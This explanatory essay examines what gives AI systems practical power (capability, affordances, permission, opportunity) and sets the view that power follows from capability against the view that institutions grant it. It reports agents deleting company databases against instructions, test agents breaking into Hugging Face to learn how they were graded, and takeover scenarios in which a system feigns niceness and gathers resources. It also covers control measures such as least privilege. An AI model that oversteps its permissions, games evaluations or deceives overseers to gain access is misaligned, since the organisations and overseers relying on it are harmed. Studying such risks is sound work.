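# Capability, affordances and opportunity: what an AI system's practical power consists of

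## What capability, affordances, permission and opportunity mean

An AI system's practical power is what it can bring about in the world. Part of this power comes from what training has enabled the system to work out and do. The rest comes from its surroundings: the tools people connect it to, the accounts it holds, the rules on using them, and whether circumstances at a given moment would let an attempt succeed. Researchers and regulators have begun to give these parts separate names, though they do not all use the same ones.

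A single language model might pass through four settings. In the first, its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it responds, are stored on a disk and no computer is running them, so the model can do nothing. Next, a company loads the weights onto a computer with no network connection, and staff type questions into it. The model can now affect the world only through the people who read its answers. Then the company turns it into an agent by adding software that lets it take one action after another, and gives it a command line and an email account. It can now run programs, change files and write to strangers. Finally, the company runs several hundred copies at once, all with administrator credentials, the passwords that let their holder read any file on the network, create accounts and switch off the logs.

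The model's weights are the same in every setting. *Capability* means what a system can compute, plan or do if it has suitable inputs, tools and access, so the model on the disk is as capable as each of the several hundred copies, just as a pianist can still play in a room without a piano (philosophers distinguish general from specific ability here). The company adds *affordances*, which are resources, tools, channels or forms of access through which a system can affect the world. Moving from the disk to the offline computer adds computing power and a human reader. The agent setting adds two tools and raises the question of *permission*, the authorisation to use an affordance in a given way, such as whether the agent may email customers or only colleagues. Administrator credentials widen both access and permission, since the network's own software treats whoever holds them as authorised.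 The last setting also adds *opportunity*, a state of the world, at a particular time, in which an attempt would succeed. Several hundred agents running day and night will be active at many more such moments than one agent that somebody starts on weekday mornings.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, published by the evaluation group Apollo Research in November 2023, gives an example much like the disk: a trained system in cold storage already has the ability to behave as a chatbot, but cannot do so until somebody loads and runs it. The paper then divides capability into what a system could do with any access whatever, with the access it has now, and with the access it could get. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose AI models, makes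 a similar distinction. Under its definitions, versions of a model with different tools are still versions of the same model. It includes "capabilities to use tools" in one list of risk sources and "access to tools" in another. This makes sense because a model that has learned to operate a web browser keeps the skill when somebody takes the browser away.

Systems with identical weights can still differ in capability. Sharkey and colleagues count the standing instructions and reference databases that an operator attaches to a model as part of the AI system, because these change what it can do. In their hypothetical example, a model with no skill at cyberattacks may be able to use an attack tool because its instructions contain the tool's documentation. Whether that documentation is a resource given to the system or part of a more capable system depends on where one draws the system's boundary,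 and there is no obviously right place to draw it. The same difficulty arises with computing power and the ability to run many copies, both of which the EU code lists under affordances.

*Propensity* is a system's tendency to do one of the things it can do rather than another. A chatbot that refuses to write abusive text can usually still write it, as users discover when they find a prompt that gets past the refusal. Practical power combines capability, affordance and opportunity but not propensity, so a system that could wipe a database has the power to do so whether or not it tends to.

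In computer security, a "capability" is a kind of permission in the sense above. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), for instance, recommends that agents carry "capabilities" that name a resource, an allowed operation, limits on its value and an expiry date. Revoking one of these removes an agent's permission without reducing its skill.

### Gibson's affordances and the AI sense of the word

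The noun "affordance" comes from ecological psychology, which studies perception by looking at animals and their surroundings together. The American psychologist James J. Gibson wrote in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, that he had made up the word for what an environment offers an animal, good or bad. An object's affordances have to be measured relative to the animal's body. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but a child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the same bench can be a seat for one and not the other. Similarly, the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse, and a hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

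Gibson also insisted that an affordance does not depend on what the animal wants. The gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to send. Gibson held that the postbox always affords posting letters to any letter-writer in a community with a postal system, and that a person's needs affect only whether she pays attention to it.

AI writers mostly dropped Gibson's idea that affordances depend on the animal, though they kept his view that affordances don't depend on what the animal wants. Sharkey and colleagues define available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has, with internet access as the standard example. They describe capability, in its widest sense, and affordances as orthogonal, so either can grow while the other stays the same. On Gibson's account, affordances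 depend partly on capability. An internet connection affords browsing only to something that can browse, and an animal that grows or learns gains new affordances even if its environment stays the same.

The AI sense is more practical for an auditor, who can list a system's accounts and tools without first finding out how skilled it is. But a weak system and a strong one can have the same list, even though they can do very different things with a command line. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, advise policymakers to consider every action that an affordance could enable before granting it. Following that advice requires some estimate of the system's ability, so anyone using the AI sense still has to consider the relation between creature and surroundings that Gibson described.

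### Access without permission

Suppose an agent tidies a company's shared drive. Its account lets it delete files, but its instructions forbid it, so it has the affordance but not the permission. If it deletes a folder anyway, the effect on the drive is the same as if a manager had approved the deletion.

Stix and colleagues use the example of a social media site to show that a system can have either access or permission without the other. A system may be able to reach the site and read it without being authorised to post. It may also be authorised to post but unable to reach the site, in which case the authorisation has no effect until somebody connects the system to the site.

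How well a permission restricts an agent depends on how it is enforced. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set rules for an agent, and tried out five commercial agents. Twelve of the 21 proposals use the strictest designs, in which ordinary software checks each action against the rules or the user decides case by case. Other designs rely on another AI model to judge whether an action complies, which makes the outcome less predictable and leaves the judging model open to manipulation. In the loosest arrangement, which includes the rule about the shared drive, nothing enforces the rule and the user depends on "best-effort compliance from the agent".

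Permission, like propensity, does not appear in the definition of practical power. If software enforces a rule against deletion, the delete command fails, and the agent in effect no longer has that affordance. If the rule exists only as an instruction, the affordance is still there, and the instruction can only influence what the agent tends to do. Such instructions can fail. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. This happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

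People can also be mistaken about how much access they have given. At the software company PocketOS, a coding agent tried to fix a problem with its credentials by using an access token, a sort of password for programs. According to Techzine, the token was meant for a limited function but gave broad rights over the company's cloud infrastructure, and within seconds the database and all its available backups were gone. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that the agent also had instructions not to run destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. Neither the token's intended purpose nor these instructions removed the affordance.

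Companies give human employees accounts that could do great damage, usually without serious harm. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, attributes this to the checks around the formal permission, including supervision, professional duty, and the prospect of losing one's job or ending up in court. An employee may be able and authorized to do something and still hold back because the circumstances make it a bad idea. Some of these checks can be built into software, such as a second approval for large transactions. Others, such as the fear of losing a job, have no straightforward equivalent for an agent. Shajari concludes that skill and valid access together are not a sufficient reason to let an agent act.

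### Access without an opening

An agent's opportunities can change from one moment to the next while its access stays the same. Suppose an agent has lasting access to a payment system, and a clerk reviews every payment before the money leaves. One day the clerk is away from noon until one, nobody covers, and payments go out unreviewed. The agent has the same skill, account and permissions at 12.05 as it had at 11.55, but a mistaken or fraudulent payment that the clerk would have stopped at 11.55 now goes through. The unreviewed hour is a *window*, which means a temporary opportunity.

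Sharkey and colleagues count opportunities as affordances, and Stix and colleagues adopt their definition. The definition is reasonable enough for deciding which tools to connect before a system goes into use. But it obscures temporary opportunities such as the lunch hour, because a list of the agent's accounts would be the same all day.

Permission can also change between an approval and the act it approves. Shajari describes a trading agent whose order is approved and then waits in a queue. While it waits, new evidence shows that the agent's trading limit is no longer justified, so the limit drops, even though neither the agent nor the policy has changed. Software that treats the queued order as already approved will still send it. Shajari proposes attaching a version number to the agent's current authority and having the last checkpoint reject any order with an old number.

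### Why the split matters

Two people who have read the same test results can agree on how able a system is and still disagree about how dangerous it is. One may expect the system to answer customers' questions, while the other has heard that it will manage cloud servers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws nearly the same contrast between a system with access to cloud infrastructure, which has chances to set up new computing resources or copy model weights out, and a customer service chatbot, which has no such chances. To settle their disagreement, the two people need to find out what the company intends to connect the system to, which further testing of the model won't reveal.

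The factors also need different remedies, often from different people. Developers change capability and propensity mainly by training, and capability can rise greatly while the model has almost no access. Sharkey and colleagues point out, for example, that a model learning from a fixed body of text can only output predictions of that text during training. Whoever deploys the model changes its affordances by connecting tools or releasing it more widely. Security work helps to make the access a model has in practice match the access it has on paper, which did not match at PocketOS. Closing the window in the payment system requires a second clerk.

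Stix and colleagues base their policy advice on this difference in remedies. Researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would let a system escape human control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. Access and permissions are easier to control, so they advise restricting these first and giving a system only what its task requires. They concede that the restrictions may not last. Restricting access makes a system less useful, which creates commercial pressure to loosen the limits, and a much more advanced system might persuade people to grant it more access or get around the limits without their help.

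People disagree about how seriously to take that possibility and about where an AI system's power comes from. Some think power follows from capability, because a sufficiently skilled system will find or win the access it needs. On this view, a list of its current accounts describes only its starting position. Others think power is granted, because people and institutions provide the accounts, money and legal authority and can refuse to, and a clever system with none of these can do very little. A third view is that power requires both skill and access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies this third view to loss of control, which it describes as requiring sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment in which systems "have or can gain the access and opportunity to cause harm". The words "can gain" are also compatible with the first view, that a capable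 enough system would get the missing access itself.

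## The view that power follows from capability

People who think an AI system's power follows from its capability often start from the example of humans. Nick Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) attributes humanity's dominance of the Earth to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. Those brains also produced the social organisation and technology that modern civilisation rests on. Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name applies the idea to machines. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the book, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans could come to depend in the same way on a machine with greater general intelligence. Early humans started with only their hands, their voices and whatever lay around them, and acquired everything else without anyone granting them access to it.

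Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), use "intelligence" to mean everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including whatever lets an orator move a crowd. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the book's online supplement, they agree that nerds do not run the world and that charismatic politicians and chief executives often do, but reply that charisma also comes from the brain.

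### From skill to access

An AI system can use some skills to gain access. Bostrom (2014, chapter 6) lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to a system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* (Grace, 2014), written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises what each one is for. Hacking gets hardware, money and infrastructure. Social manipulation wins support, economic productivity earns money, and technology research can produce military force, surveillance or space transport. The other two, strategising and intelligence amplification (making oneself smarter), bring in nothing directly but improve everything else. A system need not start with all six, since one that was very good at AI research could build its own social skills.

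A system can exchange what it gets for other things. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of aim, a definition taken from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for AI risk. Money and control of computing technology are examples. Things that are useful for almost any aim are also useful for getting more access. A system with money can rent computers and use them to do work that people come to rely on, and people tend to listen to a supplier they rely on.

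In human careers, capability sometimes leads to power. A woman might join a freight company as a junior clerk, with a laptop and permission to read last year's invoices. She notices that the company has been paying one haulier twice for the same journeys, so her manager lets her into the live accounts. She finds more savings there, and the following spring the finance director gives her a small budget, which she spends on two assistants and better software. Now she can tell the depots which routes lose money, so depot managers start ringing her before they sign contracts, and when the head of operations retires she gets the job. A less able clerk who had started with the budget and the assistants might have lost both by then. After fifteen years, the first clerk's original permissions explain almost nothing about what she can do in the company.

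People who hold this view expect a very capable AI system to rise in this way much faster, so its starting access would matter less as its capability grew. Affordances would then be a delayed effect of capability rather than a separate factor. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, what a system could do with the access it can get would approach what it could do with any possible access.

The argument depends on resources growing quickly. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a forum post named after the security term for gaining rights that nobody gave you, points out that assets are much easier to get if you already have some. It suggests that, as a first approximation, power grows in proportion to existing power, and therefore exponentially. If a system's resources double every *d* days, cutting its starting resources by a factor of *k* sets it back by *d* × log₂ *k* days. A system that starts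 with a hundredth of the resources is therefore between six and seven doublings behind, which is more than six years if resources double every year but about a week if they double every day.

In these terms, the view is that capability determines *d*, and that a capable enough system would have a very short *d*. This could be wrong because a system that starts with nothing has nothing to double. It could also be wrong because *d* may depend less on the system's skill than on other people and on how long physical processes take.

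### Power that people hand over

An AI system might not have to seize access to the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that developers will supply much of it themselves, because an assistant that can read email and use the web makes more money than one that can't. They also think an AI system can hardly be both useful and contained. A computer buried in concrete is safe but useless, while asking a system to invent a new technology already gives it a great deal of influence. Even if the system may talk only to one person, Alice, it can act physically through her if she follows instructions she doesn't fully understand to build something no human could design.

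Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that AI will not remain a tool that gives power to its user. He expects it to increasingly "absorb power" as it becomes more intelligent, general and especially autonomous, so that whoever built superintelligence first would not control it for long, if at all. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, he wrote that companies and countries are racing because each believes that intelligence equals power and that it would be the best steward of that power. Aguirre argues that the power would not go to them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, takes this to mean that humanity could survive and still be disempowered.

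Aguirre illustrates the problem with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. While the company works for a year, she lives through about a week. She may keep all her formal authority, but she loses most of her practical power, because by the time she has read a report and replied to it, the staff have been making decisions for months.

Aguirre's case is partly about capability. He argues that control sets humans against something faster and more strategic than they are, and that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too quickly and deeply for human control to mean much. But he also blames competition and economic pressure to delegate, and people choose whether to delegate. Someone who thinks that power is granted can accept this second part of the argument and conclude that companies should delegate less.

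### Time and physical limits

Turning one kind of access into another takes time, and only some of that time is spent thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, using the example of a three-hour grocery trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is only two and a half times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast. Similarly, minds that think a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments.

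They reply that better thinking can also shorten the wait. A good enough reasoner may realise that existing data contain the answer, or may replace one slow test with many quick ones. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years using improved methods and equipment. They also cite Einstein's general theory of relativity, which astronomers first tested on new data in 1919. Careful thinkers could tell before then that it was right, because it accounted for known oddities in Mercury's orbit.

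The Einstein case is the better evidence for their claim, since very little new data went into the theory. But astronomers had already observed Mercury, and thinking can't always replace an observation nobody has made. The genome project shows that clever people can remove bottlenecks, though it still took thirteen years. The project also had a planned budget of $3 billion, and large budgets are among the things the view is supposed to explain.

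More intelligence helps very little against some limits. The weather is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow exponentially, and after about ten days a detailed forecast is no better than a guess from historical averages. If errors in a system double every day, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by one day, and reducing it a thousandfold extends the forecast by only about ten. If some human behaviour is unpredictable for similar reasons, even a superintelligence could not plan a long campaign of persuasion in detail.

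An agent can often manage without long-range forecasts. A sailor doesn't need to know next week's wind if she can adjust the sails when it changes, but she has to be on the boat to do that. In cases like this, skill can replace prediction only if the agent keeps its access to whatever it is steering, so even a highly skilled agent needs that access as well.

### Opponents

Bostrom's definition of a superpower takes opponents into account because, as Grace explains, a skill qualifies only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system with such a lead could probably get a lot of access, but it is harder to say whether any system would ever have one.

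The economist Robin Hanson sees no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. In a passage that Brundage quotes in a review of Bostrom's book, Hanson argues that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it". *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* explains Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky through a story about a potion that makes a company's employees work ten times faster. The company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought some. Yudkowsky expects something like the takeover, while Hanson expects many fast competitors.

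Even if Hanson is right, humans might not keep their power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust rather than from brilliant scheming, but he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means. No single AI system would dominate in that world, but AI systems as a group could come to run most of the economy.

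Opponents can also change the rules. Money is useful to a system only while people accept it. When Grace's reading group discussed a share-trading AI that collects trillions of dollars, one member said the world wouldn't tolerate this and would shut down electronic trading, making people buy shares in person and on paper.

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* makes a similar point about what it calls keyholder power. A rich person can move money because banks have set up accounts that respond to their passwords and documents, which a brilliant stranger lacks. The post suggests that a sufficiently superior intelligence could still make a sudden leap in power. But it leaves open whether any individual has made such a drastic and rapid leap since humans began allocating resources by privilege, and suggests that doing so may get harder as people put more of the world behind such access controls.

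Supporters of the view reply that a clever system would find people to help it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, mention crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. This example is weaker support than it looks, because such bosses usually had an organisation, money and a reputation before they were locked up. It shows that people can keep influence after losing access, but not that they can gain it from a cell through skill alone.

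Their example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered its users, is more relevant. When OpenAI turned it off, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to recruit supporters. Still, those users could only put pressure on OpenAI, which controlled the servers.

Opponents might also react too late. In the takeover scenario that Grace summarises, the system pretends to be nice while it prepares, so people may see no reason to resist until it is ready.

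### Culture and tools

The comparison with other animals also has problems. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, but that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a future machine's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

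The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, answered in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that the view doesn't need power to rise in proportion to intelligence. Human power has important limits too, and humans still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. That seems right, but this advantage could come from something other than individual intelligence.

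Culture is the main alternative explanation for human power. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich told Harvard Magazine (2023) that human cultural capacities "didn't just pop up as a byproduct of intelligence" but were a specialised product of natural selection. He argues in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* that genes and culture have shaped each other for over a million years. A member of Grace's reading group noted that people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but far less power. Writing, farming and machines account for much of the difference, and no individual invented them all.

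Another member replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. A stronger reply for holders of the view is that an AI system gets human culture with almost no effort. Bostrom pointed out in 2009 that each new copy of a machine mind could start with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated, whereas every human child has to learn from the beginning. Language models have since made this more plausible, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

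The reply works better for knowledge than for tools. A new copy of a model inherits the contents of the chemistry textbook but not the chemical plant. Much of what earlier generations left us is physical or institutional, such as ports, power stations and courts that enforce contracts. People own and run these things, so an AI system would still have to gain access to them.

### Why restrictions would buy only a delay

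If power follows from capability, restricting a very capable system's access can only slow it down. In an interview quoted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom said that cutting a system off from the internet or from robotic arms could be useful in the early stages, but that nobody should expect to contain a superintelligence "forever, or even for a short time". On this view, restrictions of the kind that Stix and colleagues recommend would be useful mainly because they give people time to make the system's goals safe. Aguirre does allow that lasting control might be possible in theory with formally verified systems, whose designers prove mathematically how they will behave, if developers expanded their capability gradually.

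People who think that power is granted, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, deny that restrictions must fail in this way. The relevant cases are those where people tried to withhold access, which companies eager to connect AI systems to email and the web were not doing. The agent at PocketOS needed little skill, because its token already gave it broad rights. Better evidence that power follows from capability would be a capable system that gained access its owners had withheld, when a weaker system with the same accounts could not. If the view is right, then when two equally capable systems start with different amounts of access, the one with less should eventually catch up, and it should do so sooner when both are more capable.

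## The view that power is granted by people and institutions

On the opposing view, a system that starts with less access catches up only if somebody gives it more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people reorganised their work around them, and they regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Because the title had misled some readers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

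### Capability, power and the two arrows

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" mixes up capability and power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment", which is close to practical power, and say AI's effects on the world depend on power rather than intelligence. They attribute human power to technology, since human biology has changed little. They regard modern people, who can alter the planet's climate, as already "superintelligent" by the standards of people without technology.

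Like the earlier argument about culture, this suggests that much of a person's power depends on other people. A surgeon is probably no cleverer than a Stone Age hunter, and most of what she can do for a patient depends on a hospital that employs her, a company that makes anaesthetics and a medical board that licenses her. Any of them could stop her from operating without making her less skilled.

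*AI as Normal Technology* divides the worry about advanced AI into two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and say that it doesn't matter whether anyone calls it superhuman. People can intervene at the first step by stopping capable systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe, or at the second by trying to make sure that a system which already has such power doesn't act against human interests. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who expect superintelligence are pessimistic about intervening at the first step, so they rely on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend, at the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on the first step, keeping AI systems from acquiring that much power.

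This is a fair description of Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that anyone can contain a useful AI system. It is less fair to other safety researchers, such as Stix and colleagues, who want to restrict access because nobody knows which capabilities are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt alignment partly because of misuse. Whether a text does harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked for a persuasive email can't determine whether the email is for marketing or phishing, and the attacker combines many innocent-looking steps in software the model never sees. A company could give the model more information about its users to help it infer their intentions, but that would widen the model's access to private data. Email filters and browser warnings can catch a phishing message whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the same defences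 to help against a misaligned system that attacks without being told to.

### How people would withhold power

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods of control that fall between keeping a "galaxy brain" in a box and having a person approve every action. These methods come mostly from computer security and from the engineering of dangerous machinery. Requiring approval for every action would lose most of the benefit of automation, so either the approver would start approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor would win.

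Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an agent to order medicines. Under the principle of *least privilege*, which gives each user only the access a task needs, the agent can order from approved suppliers but can't add a supplier or read patients' records. A circuit breaker stops all orders if the day's spending passes a limit. If the agent crashes, a fail-safe reorders last month's quantities. The pharmacist can reverse any order until the evening, and an auditor reviews the order records every month.

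Least privilege acts directly on the first arrow by removing affordances. Auditing leaves the agent's affordances in place but helps the hospital decide whether to keep trusting it. This is useful only if the hospital can still withdraw that trust, which gets harder if the staff who used to order medicines by hand have left.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to supervising machines. They admit that removing human checkpoints to save time will be an "ever-present temptation".

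### The prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world mental tasks in which AI can far outperform humans, as it does in chess. In many others, they argue, people already perform about as well as anyone could, because the remaining errors come from randomness in the events themselves. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If either prediction proved badly wrong, the first arrow would be harder to block, since a system could anticipate its supervisors' moves or talk them into giving it more access.

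Human forecasters were clearly ahead when the essay came out. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores against the professionals. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
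|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four places on the individual leaderboard, but they took six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

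A second source of evidence is ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI explains that it asks about events whose outcomes are not yet known, so models cannot have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates others from databases of, for example, economic statistics and share prices. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a post on an update to the test, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger contrasted the statistician Nate Silver's guess that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years with the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one to two. Cowen's guess looks much better now. In July 2026 the best AI entries had probably drawn level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's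 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a human baseline from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus comparison is better evidence on this point because its professionals compete afresh each season. Another problem is that forecasters receive the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 entrants had done worse than the price they were given and that none had reliably beaten it. A model could therefore get a respectable score on these questions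 by repeating the price.

Some people think AI is already ahead of the best human forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him, though founders whose bots lost everything would be less likely to mention it. Several papers also claim that models beat superforecasters, but they tested the models on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats these papers as inconclusive because information about the outcome can leak into such tests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) is more measured. De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, and he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he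 could also point to a public leaderboard on which a bot was in first place.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not pull meaningfully ahead of humans has narrowly held so far in the best public comparisons. If randomness limits both, the bots should level off at about the human score. If the bots pass that score, human performance was never near the limit. The bots' change from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to tell which is happening, and both tests mix geopolitical questions with other kinds.

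### The prediction about persuasion

The second prediction is harder to test, because the person has to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that participants in persuasion experiments often lose nothing by being persuaded. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for example, asked some people only whether they believed a claim, and tried to get others to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

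The best-known result since then has the same weakness. Salvi and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4, when it had personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than human debaters in online debates, where people lose nothing by conceding a point.

Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while either a language model or a paid human tried to influence them. The model was better than the humans at steering quiz takers towards wrong answers, which cost them money. This counts against the prediction, although the sums were small and the human persuaders were ordinary participants without training in persuasion. The quiz takers also didn't know the advice was bad for them, but most victims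 of fraud don't know this either.

Families have blamed chatbots for several suicides, including that of a Belgian man who had talked to one for weeks. These cases can't settle whether the prediction is right, because there is no human persuader to compare the chatbot with and the cause of a death is hard to establish.

The comparison with trained humans may not matter very much for the first arrow. Human fraudsters already talk employees into giving them passwords. An AI system that was only as persuasive as a competent fraudster, but could telephone thousands of employees, would get a lot of access.

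### Whether organisations will hold back

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. This is their answer to the objection that organisations may grant power quickly because it is profitable. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of a factory. They also think poorly controlled AI would be "too error prone to make business sense".

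Their historical evidence is mostly about how slowly organisations change. They compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old methods. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

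Hours of use are a poor measure of power, though. An agent that works for ten minutes a day may hold the passwords to a whole company, as the agents at Replit and PocketOS showed on a smaller scale. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the slow adoption of AI in medicine using Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. But hospitals had adopted it before anyone established that it didn't work, so the example is also some evidence against slow adoption.

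Self-driving cars are a better example for Narayanan and Kapoor. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence. Regulators could see who had caused a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently, since competition pushed companies towards more aggressive recommendation algorithms and the harms were hard to attribute to any one product. Agents that work inside a company's computer systems might resemble either case, depending on whether anyone outside the company learns of their mistakes.

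Kapoor and Narayanan changed some of these views after events in 2026. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity.

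The first admission is a major one because the view relies on whoever grants power to be careful. Kapoor and Narayanan still believe that known methods would have prevented the break-in, and that extra spending on control would achieve more than extra spending on alignment. But their original essay said that keeping control required no technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They now say that control is not a solved problem, and that people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in it. They want funding for research, for turning known techniques into usable tools, and for making companies adopt them. The agents also obtained access that OpenAI had not meant to give them, which is closer to what the capability view predicts, even if weak precautions made it easier.

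If people grant power, it should be possible to find out who granted it. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue". They think investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than management's decisions risk building the company's defence for it.

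Another difficulty with granting trust in stages is that a system could behave well in minor tasks to get major ones. In the earlier freight company example, the clerk rose by doing good work at each level, and her managers would have promoted her even if she had been planning to rob them. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals, which no employer can do with a clerk. They also count on financial controls and safety rules to limit the damage if a deceptive system gets through. These are good reasons to keep some controls after promotion, but they don't make the early tests more informative.

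*AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need deeper analysis. This is a large omission for a theory about who grants power. Armed forces have an unusually strong reason to hand decisions to AI before a rival does, and they may hand over weapons too. By September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were listing military AI among the specific risks that need their own defences.

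### When the humans add little

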